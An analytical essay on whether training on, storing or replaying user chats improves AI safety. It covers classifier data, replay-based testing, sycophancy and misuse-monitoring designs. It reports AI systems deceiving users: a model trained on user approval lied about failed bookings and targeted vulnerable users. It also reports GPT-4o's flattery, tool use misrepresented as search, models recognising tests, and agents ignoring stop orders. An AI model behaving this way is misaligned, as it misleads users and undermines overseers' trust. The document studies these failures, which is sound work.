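Anthropic had an alternative to training its classifiers on the misjudged chats. A developer that knows its classifiers misjudge CVs can write a thousand fictional ones and train on those. Anthropic took this approach to a related problem, Claude's refusal of harmless requests. In remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said it looked at the topics of users' chats, then hired people to write new examples on those topics and generated others with AI.

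### The missing comparison

No developer appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to train one classifier with real chats and another without them, then compare their mistakes on the same traffic.

The existing results show how much can be done with AI-generated training data. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" block attempts to get help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company writes rules about what to block, then uses AI to generate training examples that fit them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a test on 5,000 real Claude conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the refusal rate to 0.05% in a month-long trial on real traffic. Their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains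 little of the fall. The classifiers also held up well in about 1,700 hours of attempts to break them.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve their classifiers further. But they also found that one type of classifier did no better with more than a quarter of their examples, so more data doesn't always help.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a bigger improvement. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that redirected almost all biology questions to a weaker model. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and used the new rules to produce training data, which cut these redirections by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic did not mention user chats as a source of that data.

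Some developers combine real user queries with generated ones. *Fence* (2026) describes a classifier for prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions that override those of the model's developer. The classifier's developers started from 500 harmless user queries and generated 500 unsafe ones, but tested the classifier only on real queries.

Invented data may work unusually well for weapons, because real attempts are rare and experts know roughly what to look for. Real chats probably help more with fraud, because it is more common and fraudsters keep changing their methods. This is a reasonable guess, but it shouldn't carry much weight without a comparison of invented data and real chats.

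### Real chats as tests

The strongest evidence that chats improve safety comes from using them to test models, not to train them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking a real conversation, deleting the chatbot's last reply, and having an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the new replies for problems such as lying about tool use. After release, OpenAI can compare its predictions with how the model actually behaved.

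*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million chats and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. When a problem became much more or less common from one model to the next, replaying the chats predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Replaying them would also have revealed, before release, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web tool as a calculator but presented the action as a search.

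Tests that replay real chats are also harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed chats as tests, but almost 100% of some traditional evaluations. This matters for alignment because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

The method predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 problems, its predictions were no better overall than assuming that each problem would stay as common as before. It also can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

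OpenAI used only chats from people who allow their data to be used for model improvement. One setting therefore controls both training and this kind of testing, though many people might accept the testing but refuse the training.

### How approval can teach flattery

The main safety argument against training on user data is that user feedback can reward false claims. Suppose a chatbot tries to book a flight and the booking fails. When the chatbot admits the failure, the annoyed user gives it a thumbs down. In another conversation, it happens to claim that a failed booking worked, and the user, who sees only the reply, gives it a thumbs up.

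The developer then adjusts the model to make replies like the second one more likely. In the next round, more replies contain the lie and win approval, so training strengthens the habit again, even if nobody wants a dishonest chatbot.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. The conversations covered booking travel, therapy-style talks, advice about a risky choice, and politics. After each round, they retrained the model on the thumbs up and thumbs down it had received.

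Within a few rounds of training, the model was lying about failed bookings and encouraging simulated users to take drugs or steal. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from cues in the conversation and target them, while treating nearly everyone else properly.

Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly showed little change, so a developer relying on them could have released the model without noticing the harmful behaviour.

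These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the set-ups were unrealistic. The experiment shows that rewarding approval can produce manipulation, but it does not measure how often this would happen with real people.

### The GPT-4o update

A milder version happened to OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it excessively eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ("Sycophancy" is the usual term for this kind of flattery.)

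OpenAI added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one would expect with a model that flatters people. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on the 27th, and began restoring the old version the next day.

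User feedback had helped cause the problem, but it was also one of the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. The withdrawal was a substantive change in alignment made within days. Users could see this failure in their own chats, but they cannot see what a company does with its training data.

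### What newer research says about flattery

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, suggests that the link between human feedback and flattery is weaker than the GPT-4o episode might imply. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, separated deserved agreement from agreement with claims that the model should have challenged, then examined three collections of human choices between chatbot replies.

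People slightly preferred the more agreeable reply. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. The rest were ties. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points.

Preferences varied widely around these averages. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap in favor of the more agreeable reply rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while people in the five-country dataset slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The Chatbot Arena result is concerning because its voters are probably closer to the people who press thumbs up in ChatGPT.

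Flattery can also arise without training on anyone's chats. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge reward values such as empathy and supportiveness, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the judge played those values down. Placing a profile of the user just before their question raised inappropriate agreement more, by about 7 points across 14 models. Someone who has opted out of training could therefore still get more flattering answers from a chatbot that stores information about them.

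Warning users about sycophancy may not protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that sometimes favours replies supporting the user's existing beliefs. In the model, even a user who knows the chatbot does this can become confident in something false. If the flattery is too heavy, the user notices and grows sceptical, so mild flattery may be harder to guard against.

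### Repeating private text

Models can also memorise parts of their training data and repeat them to strangers. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and some contained people's names and contact details. GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, but a model trained on chats could reveal things that a person had never published.

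Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times, and most chats appear only once. Filtering out names and addresses also reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't eliminate it. The best-known studies of training-data extraction concern web text, so it is unclear how often a current chatbot would repeat a stranger's conversation.

Mireshghallah and Li think researchers worry too much about memorisation compared with other privacy risks. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection against direct leaks. Public links exposed more than 370,000 Grok conversations without any memorisation. For most users, a company storing their chats for five years is probably a bigger risk than a model memorising them, but a ban on training would remove only the memorisation risk.

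### Who is missing after an opt-out

Opt-outs shrink the data, but they can also distort it, because the people who refuse may use chatbots differently from those who stay.

In an invented example, a company wants to train a classifier on 1,000 chats in which people ask how to break into a computer network. Security staff testing their own employers' systems wrote 900 of them, and criminals wrote the other 100. The two groups phrase their questions the same way. Because their work is confidential, 80% of the security staff have opted out, compared with 40% of the criminals.

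| | Security staff | Criminals | Criminals' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Chats left after opt-outs | 180 | 60 | 25% |

Suppose the company blocks any type of request it thinks is more than 20% likely to come from a criminal. With all the chats, it would correctly estimate 10% and answer. With only the remaining chats, it would estimate 25% and block everyone, including the 900 people doing their jobs. Collecting ten times as many chats would not help, since the estimate would still be 25%.

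The company could correct the estimate if it knew the opt-out rate in each group. It would count each remaining security worker's chat five times (1 ÷ 0.2) and each criminal's about 1.67 times (1 ÷ 0.6), which restores the original 900 and 100. But criminals don't identify themselves, so those rates would be hard to measure.

Anthropic can train safety models on flagged chats even from people who opted out, which only partly makes up for the data lost to opt-outs. Flagged chats include the classifier's correct catches and its false alarms, but not the misuse it missed, which is the data most needed to improve it.

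No one seems to have published a comparison of users who refuse to let their chats be used for training with users who allow it. OpenAI's replay study can't provide one because the company excluded refusers both when it made its predictions and when it checked them. It also excluded temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attached files. The predictions could therefore be wrong for people outside the sample even if they were accurate for those in it.

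### Learning from chats without training on them

Clio, the Anthropic tool that uncovered the CV problem, uses a language model to summarise each conversation, then groups similar summaries and describes each group. In its ordinary form, it instructs the model to leave out private details, discards groups that are too small, and has a model check the final descriptions. Anthropic's staff can then see, without reading any chats, that many people are asking for help with traffic planning, for example. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

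Clio can find misuse that a classifier looking at one chat at a time would miss. It uncovered a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, although none of their individual chats broke the rules. But because it looks for patterns across many chats, it would probably miss one person planning serious harm. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off some of the privacy protections and can trace results to individual accounts, so aggregated analysis is less private in the cases where it helps safety most.

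The ordinary protections have limits too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study Claude conversations through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic drew about 250,000 chats for each team. An outside audit found no way to identify users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker among the researchers or their acquaintances. Their own attack might be impractical on the real system, but they want a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Clio does not have.

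Another option is to ask people to donate their conversations. WildChat is a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who explicitly agreed to the release of their chats, with identifying details removed. This is more open than a switch in a settings menu, but consent is still bundled with access. Mireshghallah and Li point out that many users of such services either can't afford a paid chatbot or live where they can't get one.

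Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat, a public dataset, could replace OpenAI's private data for predicting how often models behave badly. They replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five newer models. For three recent GPT-5 models, the predicted rates were within roughly a factor of three of the real ones on average, even though the chats were two or three years old. In OpenAI's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private chats.

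WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for problems connected with agents, such as a model misrepresenting the work it had done, than for other problems. Most of the conversations are short, and 3% of the sample consisted only of a greeting. People who know that strangers will read their chats may also avoid sensitive subjects.

### What a ban, an opt-in rule and an opt-out rule would do

Banning training on user chats would make models less safe, but the published results don't show by how much. Developers can already build good classifiers from invented examples, at least for weapons. The ban would also stop companies from rewarding models for users' approval and prevent new models from memorising users' chats. Models would still flatter users, because paid raters, AI judges and a chatbot's memory can also encourage flattery. Safety would suffer more if the ban also covered testing,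 because OpenAI would then have to rely on a public dataset such as WildChat, which gives much weaker predictions for agents.

Under an opt-in rule, a large company would probably still have enough chats for most tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a tester needs about 3 ÷ *p* chats, where *p* is the share of chats in which the failure occurs. A failure that happens once in 10 million chats therefore requires about 30 million. If 10% of users agreed, a chatbot with a billion chats a month would collect more than that in two weeks, though replaying them all would be expensive. The greater danger is that the users who agreed would differ from those who didn't. A company could reduce this risk by recruiting people from groups that rarely agree, or by comparing the topics of the consenting users' chats with everyone else's.

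An opt-out rule is useful for safety because it gives developers the most data and probably the least distorted sample. But it also lets them train models to win users' approval, and OpenAI can use a conversation the user has rated even if that user has opted out. The safety case for collecting chats by default is strongest for testing models, plausible for training fraud classifiers, and weakest for rewarding models for thumbs-up ratings. A company that wanted the chats mainly for safety could give users one setting for testing and classifiers and another for all other training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to offer that choice.

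## The 2026 dispute over storing business customers' data for misuse monitoring

In June 2026 Anthropic told business customers with zero data retention that they could use its most capable models only if they let it store their data for 30 days. Anthropic wanted to search the data for cyberattacks and other serious misuse, and did not plan to train on it. Many customers objected, and by November Anthropic had built them an alternative.

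This dispute is a better test of whether pressure over data can make AI less safe than the Zoom and Google disputes were. Anthropic risked losing part of its misuse monitoring, whereas Zoom and Google risked losing some training data when they gave in to their critics.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology, that let Anthropic offer it more widely. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep both models' prompts and outputs on every platform that offered them.

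Most customers saw no difference, because Anthropic already stored their data. OpenAI also keeps logs of most API traffic for up to 30 days by default, according to its documentation. The rule affected only organisations that had negotiated an exemption from storage. It worked much like bundled consent, in that a bank, for example, could keep zero data retention for its older models, but any team that wanted Fable 5 had to turn storage on.

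Even under zero data retention, Anthropic's agreements let it store data where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it kept the results of its safety classifiers regardless. Under the June change, it would routinely store all the data.

Under Anthropic's June rules, only a small group of approved reviewers could open a stored conversation, and only if Anthropic's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required otherwise. It could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

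### Why some misuse shows only across many requests

A request that looks harmless by itself can be worrying when combined with another. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Many people have good reasons to ask any one of these questions, but fewer have good reasons to ask all of them.

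To illustrate how much this helps with invented numbers, suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of them controlled by attackers. In a given month, 90% of the attackers and 5% of other users ask about software weaknesses. The same percentages ask about remote access, and about security tools. Flagging every account that asks about software weaknesses would catch 90 attackers and about 50,000 innocent users, far too many to review. Flagging only accounts that ask about all three subjects would catch about 73 attackers and 125 innocent users, assuming that innocent users who ask about one subject are no more likely to ask about the others.

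That assumption is too generous. If another 1,000 accounts belong to security staff who ask about all three subjects at work, the service flags about 1,200 accounts, of which only 6% belong to attackers. Somebody still has to look at each alert, and a security engineer's colleagues are the people most likely to recognise that she is doing her job.

Past requests can also help reveal stolen logins. If a thief took over the login of an accountant who normally uses Claude to reconcile invoices, the thief's requests might resemble ordinary IT work and look strange only when compared with the accountant's previous month of requests. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described real attacks in which someone used a customer's own account or API key against that customer. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026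 Risk Report* (2026).

The same monitoring can find alignment failures. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps working after its user tells it to stop. To detect this, a monitoring system needs access to both the instruction and what the agent did next.

All of this requires somebody to keep the data for a while, since a system can't compare a request with one it has already discarded. A developer could perhaps keep only a short safety score for each request, as Anthropic already did, but it would have to decide what to record before it knew which details would matter. Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, though it has not said how many more attacks it catches by keeping the full text.

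### How customers reacted

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5, and Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026) relayed the news on 10 June, one day after the launch. Windows Central described the restriction as a temporary ban and reported that Microsoft was worried about exposing customer data and corporate details to a rival. Microsoft also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it was offering customers a model that it had told its own staff not to use freely.

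Other customers held off, according to The Information. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which also sells Claude, warned customers that if they opted into retention, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Yet Anthropic told customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service, that their data would stay in their AWS environment. The two statements may refer to different products, because Anthropic also runs a separate platform on AWS where it handles the stored data itself, but a bank that read both would still have had good reason to wait.

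The rule also hindered outside testing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent evaluators withheld their private test prompts from Fable 5 because of it. They presumably feared that the developer might train on stored prompts, which would make the tests useless.

It is hard to tell how much business Anthropic lost. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) quotes an anonymous adviser to companies who described an "almost allergic reaction" and said that the industry had totally rejected the policy. Anthropic said that customers generally understood the safety benefit, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found the policy difficult to accept. Neither gave a figure for lost sales. June's usage figures would not show the policy's effect either, because Anthropic abruptly withdrew Fable 5 within two weeks of launching it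 (Willing, 2026, *Fable 5's Double Exposure*). It later brought the model back.

In July the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned companies that AI developers might absorb their know-how. This fear was more about training than storage. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't train on business data without permission, but Forlini found security experts who thought developers might learn from customers in subtler ways. Customers who accepted the stated purpose of the 30-day rule could still object to it, because they had to trust that Anthropic would never use the data for anything else.

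### OpenAI offers monitoring without holding the data

In its August risk report, Anthropic called storage "essential" for catching attacks that span many requests, but it expected the policy to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

Instead of following Anthropic, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) on 19 August, less than a week after Anthropic published the report. OpenAI accepted Anthropic's argument that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. It also remarked, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models had been available only to customers who let their AI provider keep sensitive content. Forlini reported that OpenAI saw an opportunity to win customers.

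Under Private Safety Processing, the customer stores its own prompts and outputs, and OpenAI's automated systems search them for patterns. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can appeal and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

"Zero data retention" is a slightly misleading name for this arrangement, because the customer retains the data. A customer that previously kept no copy of its prompts would now have to store them and protect them from theft and from snooping by its own employees. Many large companies probably kept such logs already.

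### Anthropic changes its design

The day after OpenAI's post, Anthropic employee Sholto Douglas wrote on X that Anthropic would also let customers hold their own data. He said the company had been developing a system for this with more than 100 customers, as The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reported.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how the safeguards let a customer keep its activity data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of this data for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities, and for signs of stolen logins. They alert the customer, whose staff decide what to do next.

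Banks heavily influenced the design. Anthropic worked with a group whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo, and it says it consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Many of these customers face strict rules about who may see legal advice or unpublished financial information, and they wanted their own trained and cleared staff to review alerts.

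The system was not ready when Anthropic announced it. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary zero data retention, and it later extended the exemption to Fable 5.2. The exemption covered only customers' internal business applications.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached customers in November. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that businesses could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the release as a public beta and reported that support for Microsoft's cloud was still to come.

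### Who holds the data and who sees it

The table compares the three designs. For Private Safety Processing it describes the version for customers with zero data retention.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some services | The customer | The customer |
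| Who runs the checks? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on services they manage |
| Who reviews alerts? | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, while OpenAI sees the category and severity | The customer |
| When may the developer's staff see content? | When automated systems flag it, or if the customer asks | When the customer shares it, or when a scan flags an image as possible child abuse | Anthropic says its staff don't need to see it |
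| Who pays? | Presumably Anthropic, for its own storage and reviewers | The customer supplies the storage, and OpenAI gave no price in its preview | The customer pays for storage and reviewers, and Anthropic charges nothing for the system |

Both newer designs still let a developer's or cloud provider's software read the text, since it could hardly search for misuse otherwise. The companies promise that their employees won't read it. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic's alerts contain no prompts or responses, and that nobody uses the data to train models or classifiers.

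OpenAI kept more power to intervene by reserving the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer, for particular models, after written notice. In one arrangement, it then stores the customer's content in encrypted form, and its staff don't read it unless the law requires them to. In another, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

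Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it also receives each alert, or what it would do if a customer ignored one. If Anthropic never learns about an alert, only the customer can stop the misuse.

### Did pressure produce a better design?

Customer review probably works better than review by Anthropic when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen an employee's login, and it can phone the employee, check whether she was travelling, and shut down the account. It can also tell a planned security test from a real attack, whereas Anthropic's reviewers would have had to guess or ask. Knowing the difference would clear many of the false alarms in the invented example.

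Anthropic also avoids keeping a large store of the most sensitive text from banks, hospitals and law firms, which would be an attractive target for thieves.

A less intrusive design might also let developers monitor more customers. Forlini reported that some businesses were considering open models, which they can run on their own computers. A developer can't see how those businesses use its model, so a strict storage rule could leave some use unmonitored.

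Suppose 1,000 organisations each face one serious attack through their AI accounts. Under the 30-day rule, 600 accept storage, and Anthropic catches 80% of the attacks on them, or 480. The other 400 switch to open models that no developer monitors. If customers hold the data themselves, 950 take part, and the new system needs to catch only 51% of the attacks on them to match the old one. These figures are made up, and the open models might be less useful to an attacker. But the example shows why a system that catches a smaller share of attacks can still catch more in total if more customers take part.

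### Did competition weaken oversight?

The clearest sign of weaker oversight is the exemption Anthropic granted while customers waited for the new system. In August, Anthropic called storage essential, but it then let eligible customers use Fable models without storage. That left only checks on one request at a time, which Anthropic had said were insufficient. The exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's August statement, though the risk may have been small because Anthropic had approved the customers and the exemption did not cover products they offered to others.

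Competition seems to be part of the explanation. Anthropic had predicted that the rule would hurt its business if competitors did not adopt it, and within a week OpenAI publicly declined to adopt it. If both companies had required storage, a bank that wanted a top model would have had fewer providers to choose from.

OpenAI's post can't be the whole cause, though. Anthropic could hardly have consulted more than 100 customers overnight, so it must have begun work on the new system before 19 August. Customers' objections probably prompted the redesign, and OpenAI's post may have led Anthropic to announce it sooner or make the interim exemption more generous.

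Private Safety Processing adds to OpenAI's monitoring of the customers who use it, because the company's existing checks for customers with zero data retention looked at each interaction separately. Competition therefore did not simply reduce monitoring at OpenAI. However, OpenAI still lists plain zero data retention as a separate option, and its documentation doesn't make clear which models or customers need the extra monitoring.

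Even the finished version of Anthropic's system has drawbacks for safety. A customer's interests differ from the public's when its own staff are misusing the model against somebody else, or when an investigation would embarrass it. A bank that ignored an alert would leave a record that its regulator might ask about, but a less closely regulated company might have less to fear from ignoring one.

Anthropic may also learn less. It said in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that it had strengthened its safeguards after each case of misuse it found. If the text of a new attack stays in a customer's cloud account, Anthropic can't study it unless the customer hands it over. The same is true when an agent goes beyond its instructions and breaks into a database, one of the behaviours the new system is meant to detect. The customer could fix its own problem without Anthropic finding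 out that the model has a more general one.

The new design probably handles stolen logins better than the 30-day rule, but it is probably worse for handling misuse by the customer and for helping the developer learn about its models' failures. Whether it is safer overall depends on how common each problem is and how often customers share what they find.

### Detection rates, false alarms and outside review

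The public evidence is limited, as neither company gave a detection rate or a false-alarm rate when it announced its system. Anthropic said it caught "several" attacks only by looking across requests, which shows that the method can work but not how many attacks it missed. The 30-day rule may have contributed little to those catches, because it was only weeks old when the report's coverage period ended and Anthropic already stored most customers' data.

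Anthropic's September threat report includes an attack that extended over time. Pogorelec describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. But every case in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which the 30-day rule does not cover. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

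That result alone doesn't show whether stored data helped. The extra safeguards on Fable and Mythos could be working well, but it's also possible that few attackers had used the models yet, or that Anthropic missed the ones who did.

Anthropic's figures on banned accounts are no better as a test. The company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that total covers every kind of violation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also says it received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 of the bans, or roughly 3%. The rate is some indication of how often the company admits a mistake, though many people who lose an account unfairly may never appeal.

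False alarms matter more once customers have to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated company now has to staff the alert queue itself. In the invented example, its reviewers would read about 16 alerts to find one attacker. If they grew tired and closed alerts unread, the alerts would not make anyone safer. Anthropic would also save less money by reducing false alarms, because its own staff would not have to read them.

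The system also lacks independent review. The banks examined the design closely, but as customers they mostly wanted to protect their data. Their approval is good evidence that the system meets banks' privacy needs but weak evidence that it catches attackers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have asked outsiders to review the August risk report but had not done so.

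A useful test would run the same simulated attacks through single-request checks, the 30-day rule and the customer-held system, then count the attacks detected and the false alarms under each. It would also need to measure how quickly customers respond to alerts, because detecting an attack achieves little if nobody acts on the alert.

### Who got the concession

For eligible customers, this was a substantive change, because their data is stored somewhere else and different people review the alerts. They can also check more than a Zoom or Google user can, since they control the storage and have logs of who accessed it, but they still can't check how much misuse the monitoring misses. By early December the public beta was less than two weeks old, too new to show whether the arrangement would last.

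Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a later version of its June rules, still requires 30-day storage for customers with zero data retention unless Anthropic has told them they qualify for the exemption. The wording on human review became looser. The June version allowed review of content flagged for "potential serious harm" or at the customer's request, while the later version gives content flagged for "potential harm" as one example of when review can happen. The later version also lets Anthropic keep data for more than 30 days if its systems have flagged it. The June version mentioned longer storage only for data in a safety investigation or data that the law required Anthropic to keep.

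As before, business customers got protections that individuals did not. The June rule did not affect Claude's Free, Pro and Max users because Anthropic already stored their chats for safety purposes. It keeps those chats for up to five years if users allow training. OpenAI's zero data retention does not cover its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, according to Axios.

A good reason not to give consumers exactly the same system is that alerts about a fraudster's personal account would go to the fraudster, whereas a bank has a security team to review alerts about its employees.

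That objection doesn't apply, however, to another option OpenAI is developing, in which it stores the data itself, encrypted with keys only the customer controls, and its staff see only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI could in principle offer something similar to consumers and let anyone it wrongly suspended share the relevant chat when they appealed. It might catch less misuse if its staff could no longer read flagged chats, and consumers often lose their keys. OpenAI designed the option for businesses, and its August announcement didn't change consumers' data settings.

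## Why pressure over consent may miss less visible risks

Business customers could object to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule because Anthropic had to tell them about it. Companies rarely tell customers how carefully they test their AI agents or how well they isolate their research systems from the internet, so hardly anyone complains when they do it badly. A company that responds mainly to complaints may therefore neglect this work.

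### A model of two kinds of work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers jobs where an employer can measure some tasks but not others. One of their examples was paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the tests and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can work better in such cases, even if the tests measure part of the job accurately.

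A simplified version of their model fits an AI company. Let e1 be its effort on visible consent practice, such as clear notices and opt-out switches, and e2 its effort on less visible safety work, such as testing agents and securing research systems. The company gains w1 for each unit of consent work, mostly from customers and good publicity. It gains w2 for each unit of the less visible work, mostly by avoiding accidents and keeping staff who care about safety. Its payoff is

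w1·e1 + w2·e2 − ½(e1² + e2² + 2k·e1·e2)

Everything after the minus sign is the cost of the work. Because of the squares, each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The number k lies between −1 and 1. If it is positive, doing more of one kind of work raises the cost of the other, and if it is negative, doing more of one lowers the cost of the other.

The company keeps adding effort of each kind until another unit would cost as much as it brings in. That gives two equations:

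w1 = e1 + k·e2

w2 = e2 + k·e1

Rewriting the top equation as e1 = w1 − k·e2 and putting that into the bottom one gives w2 = e2·(1 − k²) + k·w1, and so

e2 = (w2 − k·w1) / (1 − k²)

An outcry over consent raises w1. The table shows what the company does if w1 rises from 1 to 1.5 while w2 stays at 1.

| k | Consent work (e1) | Less visible work (e2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (they compete) | Rises from 0.67 to 1.33 | Falls from 0.67 to 0.33 |
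| 0 (no connection) | Rises from 1 to 1.5 | Stays at 1 |
| −0.5 (they help each other) | Rises from 2 to 2.67 | Rises from 2 to 2.33 |

With k at 0.5, the company halves its less visible work even though its total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67. Its managers could truthfully announce that they were doing more for trust and safety than before.

The company adds two units of consent work for every unit of less visible work it drops, so the public is worse off only if people value a unit of the less visible work more than twice as much as a unit of consent work. They easily might if the consent work produces a clearer settings menu and the less visible work prevents an agent from breaking into a hospital's computers.

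In this example, raising w2 to 1.25 would keep e2 at 0.67 after the outcry. But w2 is hard to raise because outsiders can only reward work they can see.

The numbers are invented. Unlike the original, this version leaves out noise in the employer's measurements and the employee's dislike of risk. Nobody appears to have measured k at an AI company.

### When the two kinds of work compete

Consent work and work on less visible risks could most obviously compete for staff. Engineers who spend the month before a launch building a consent screen cannot spend it checking what data a research agent can reach. But this probably matters little for most of the concessions companies have made. Lawyers can rewrite a clause in a few days without taking time from alignment researchers, so k is close to zero.

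Competition between privacy and safety work is more serious when a privacy concession removes information that safety staff need, as happened when Anthropic temporarily let some customers use its Fable models without data storage.

Work on how data moves inside the company is more likely to help with both user consent and the risks from AI agents. To honour an opt-out properly, a company has to know where it keeps each user's files and which training runs use them. It can use the same records to see what a misbehaving agent could access. Limits on sending data out of a research system protect users' uploads and contain the agent, and security staff can use one set of access logs to catch employees or programs that access data without permission.

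So k probably depends on what critics demand. Critics who ask for better wording do little for less visible work, but they might improve it by asking for proof that the company has kept opted-out data away from its training systems.

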